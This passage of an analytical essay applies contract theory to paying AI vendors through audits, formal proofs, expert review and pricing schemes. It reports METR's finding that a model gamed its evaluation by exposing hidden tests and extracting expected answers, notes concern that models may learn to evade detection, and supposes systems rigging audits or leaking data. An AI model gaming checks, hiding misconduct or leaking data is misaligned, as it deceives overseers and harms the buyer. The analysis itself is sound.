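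### When the system can interfere with the check

A random audit does not protect the company if the system can change the audit's result. If the vendor's system can make any laboratory test agree with its verdict, it can guess every answer and collect 10 per design on average, instead of the 7.2 it nets from the pipeline. The company then keeps 50 − 10 − 3 = 37.

The system only has to rig the tests that take place. The vendor would spend up to 28 to rig each test if the company tests one design in ten, and up to 280 if it tests one in a hundred. The company therefore has to protect each test better when it tests less often, which offsets some of the saving.

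The company can also refuse to pay whenever it detects rigging. If rigging is free for the vendor, this deters the vendor only if the company detects rigging more than 28 per cent of the time.

AI agents under evaluation have sometimes targeted the scorer instead of doing the task. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described how cheating affected its estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. Hidden tests and answers served as the state, and METR judged which attempts broke the rules. In one task, the model planted code in its early submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

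| How METR treats detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. A contract paying in proportion to the time horizon would pay at least 23 times as much under the last rule as under the first, so the buyer and vendor would have to agree in advance on what counts as cheating and who decides.

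The judge's independence also matters. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

The buyer cannot easily tell how much cheating it misses. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for people to notice. METR would worry more if later models seemed to behave much better, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in detected cheating could therefore mean that the contract is deterring cheating or that the audits no longer catch it.

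### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, the vendor can sometimes supply a way to check a finding along with the finding itself. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Here the state the buyer wants to learn is whether each claimed theorem is true. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42 per cent of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians have to check the rest.

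Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours of releasing them. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* attributes all three withdrawals to one sign error and adds that OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts. Mint credits OpenAI with finding the error, but Infobae credits outside experts. Because these corrections came early, they don't give an error rate for the collection.

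A Lean proof resembles the certificates in Zou's model, which an expert can hide but can't forge. A buyer could pay for one without knowing how the AI found it. But Lean certifies only the statement written in its code, which may differ from the one in the paper, so the buyer could get a valid certificate and still not have a verified paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes such a mismatch in OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not correspond to the written proof. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

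Formal proofs can also take a lot of work. The research group Epoch AI describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines of Lean code to formalise, mainly because it relied on a deep earlier result. A buyer could reduce this work by demanding formal proofs of only a tenth of the results. That tenth would have to be chosen at random, because a vendor could otherwise pick its safest proofs, and a perfect record on those would be weak evidence about the others.

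The vendor's choice of what to publish raises a similar problem. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. According to Infobae, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that OpenAI should also publish the problems the model failed to solve. A buyer would need that list to estimate the model's success rate. The buyer should also fix the questions in advance, since a vendor paid per theorem could otherwise choose easy ones.

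### Research that only experts can judge

Many research questions have no laboratory test or formal proof to settle them. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in a model's data since its training. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit to use the model, and separate credit for experiments.

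The original authors graded the results as if reviewing conference submissions, and their judgement served in place of a state. They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, although the agents had done all the engineering without help. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have favoured their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the papers unambiguously poor. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

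A buyer who had promised to pay only for an acceptable paper would have paid nothing and so been protected from bad work, though experts would have spent several days reviewing the paper. But the buyer could not have calculated a guarantee before commissioning the work, because it knew of no method the agents could use to answer such questions.

Higher pay might not have helped either. In the theory, the expert cuts corners to save himself effort or money. These agents abandoned promising ideas after small, weak experiments and left more than half of their model credit unspent, although they had nothing to gain by saving it and their instructions encouraged them to use it. Their failures seem to have come from poor judgement, which a bonus can't correct unless it leads the vendor to build a better system.

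Expert reviewing is slow, so a buyer might prefer to base payment on an AI reviewer's verdict. The agents consulted several AI reviewers. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. Another tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. A buyer who based payment on that tool's verdict could have paid for work the experts rejected.

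The stricter reviewer may not be a good basis for payment. Both papers were bad, so the experiment could not show whether the reviewer recognises good work or rejects everything. If it rejects everything, paying according to its verdict gives the vendor no incentive to do good work.

Blind review by people is also unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two committees. About half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected in a second round of review. A vendor paid for each acceptance could therefore profit by submitting many mediocre papers.

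Kirgis and colleagues found no significant sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against those claims. METR had the opposite experience, perhaps partly because its tasks had hidden tests that a model could find and exploit. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two research questions, which are too few to settle whether agents report their results honestly.

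### Paying for tokens or for results

According to *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, AI vendors usually charge a subscription or a price per token, the small unit of text that a language model reads or writes. Most buyers therefore do not pay vendors based on results.

Suppose the pipeline uses a million tokens per design, which cost the vendor 1.8. The company could pay 2.7 per million tokens, a flat 5 per design, or the bonus of 10 for a right answer. The table shows the vendor's average profit per design under each arrangement, assuming the company can't tell which model produced the tokens or whether they were useful.

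| What the vendor does | Per-token price | Flat fee | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the pipeline (right 90% of the time) | 0.9 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Runs it but uses three times as many tokens, with no gain in accuracy | 2.7 | −0.4 | 3.6 |
| Uses a cheaper model that costs 0.6 and is right 60% of the time | 2.1 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Guesses | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The vendor can profit from padding under the per-token price and from guessing under the flat fee. Only the bonus makes running the pipeline its most profitable choice. The other arrangements are still used partly because nobody has to determine the true state, and a vendor that wants repeat business may do honest work under any of them.

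Quality is harder to pay for when the product is a piece of writing, mainly because a check on any one text gives only statistical evidence of which model wrote it. *Incentivizing quality text generation via statistical contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) addresses this case.

Suppose a vendor writes ten texts, and an automatic grader passes 80 per cent of those from a good model and 50 per cent of those from a free one. Using the good model costs the vendor 2 more in total. If the buyer pays for each text that passes, it must offer at least 0.67 per pass to make the good model worthwhile for the vendor, and it pays 5.33 on average. The introduction to contract theory explains that when there are only two methods, the cheapest contract pays only for the outcome whose probability is higher under the better method by the largest factor. Here, the buyer would pay 18.8 if all ten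 texts pass and nothing otherwise, which lowers the average payment to 2.02.

But this cheaper contract works only if the vendor has no method beyond the two listed. Suppose the vendor also has a free template that gets all ten texts past the grader 2 per cent of the time and otherwise fails on all ten. Under the all-or-nothing prize, the template earns 0.38 on average, while the good model leaves the vendor only 0.02 after its cost. The vendor therefore uses the template, and nearly every text is worthless. Under the payment per text, the template would earn 0.13 and the good model 3.33. Paying per text costs the buyer more but protects it against this method, as Carroll's argument would suggest.

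A buyer who has to find the right price by trial and error should start high. In the design example, a bonus of 4.5 is just enough to make the pipeline pay the vendor better than guessing. If the company could verify every answer for free and the vendor had no other methods, the company would keep about 66 at that price. Offering 5.5 would cost it 0.9 more, whereas offering 4.4 would lead the vendor to guess and leave the company only 47.8. The introduction to contract theory notes that erring high is always safer with linear contracts, because offering slightly too large a share costs the principal only slightly more. More complicated contracts have no such simple rule, and learning the best one by trial can take far longer.

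### Harm that the payment does not measure

The argument for payment by results is that the company can let the vendor use any method, because a method that earns the vendor a high payment also produces good decisions. The same introduction suggests that paying a marketing agent based on profit or audience engagement would align its incentives with the brand's. But the agent might win engagement by making false claims about a rival, and the brand could face the consequences long after paying for the campaign.

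Carroll's guarantee assumes that a method affects the company only through the decision it leads to and the vendor's pay. Suppose the vendor's system can upload each design to an outside service that judges it for free and is right 95 per cent of the time. The vendor earns 9.5 this way, more than the 7.2 it nets from the pipeline. But competitors can then see the designs, which costs the company 15 per design. The company's decisions are worth 72.5, and it keeps 45 after the vendor's pay, the tests and the leak. Judging by the audits, the vendor would appear to be doing better than promised.

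If the company detects the leak, it can withhold the vendor's pay, but this deters the vendor only if the company detects the leak at least 24 per cent of the time. Under limited liability, the penalty cannot exceed the pay, however large the harm. If the harm falls on someone else, such as the customers whose data the system used, the company may have little reason to look for the leak.

Chen and colleagues tried to limit side effects by rejecting any training method that significantly worsened a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They warn that a method could still damage abilities they did not measure. When they applied their approach to an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they added checks, including whether the model refused harmless requests more often. Even under Carroll's contract, which does not require the buyer to list the vendor's methods,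 the buyer still has to list the harms it cares about.

The company can reduce this burden by restricting what the system can do. If it cuts off the system's internet access during the work, the designs can't leak that way. The guarantee does not fall as long as the standard pipeline still works at the same cost, because removing other methods can't make the worst case worse. But the company may lose some good methods, and the restriction may make the pipeline more expensive. If the pipeline's cost rose from 1.8 to 2.5, the bonus of 10 would guarantee 51 before the tests and 48 after them, and the company would do better to hire nobody.
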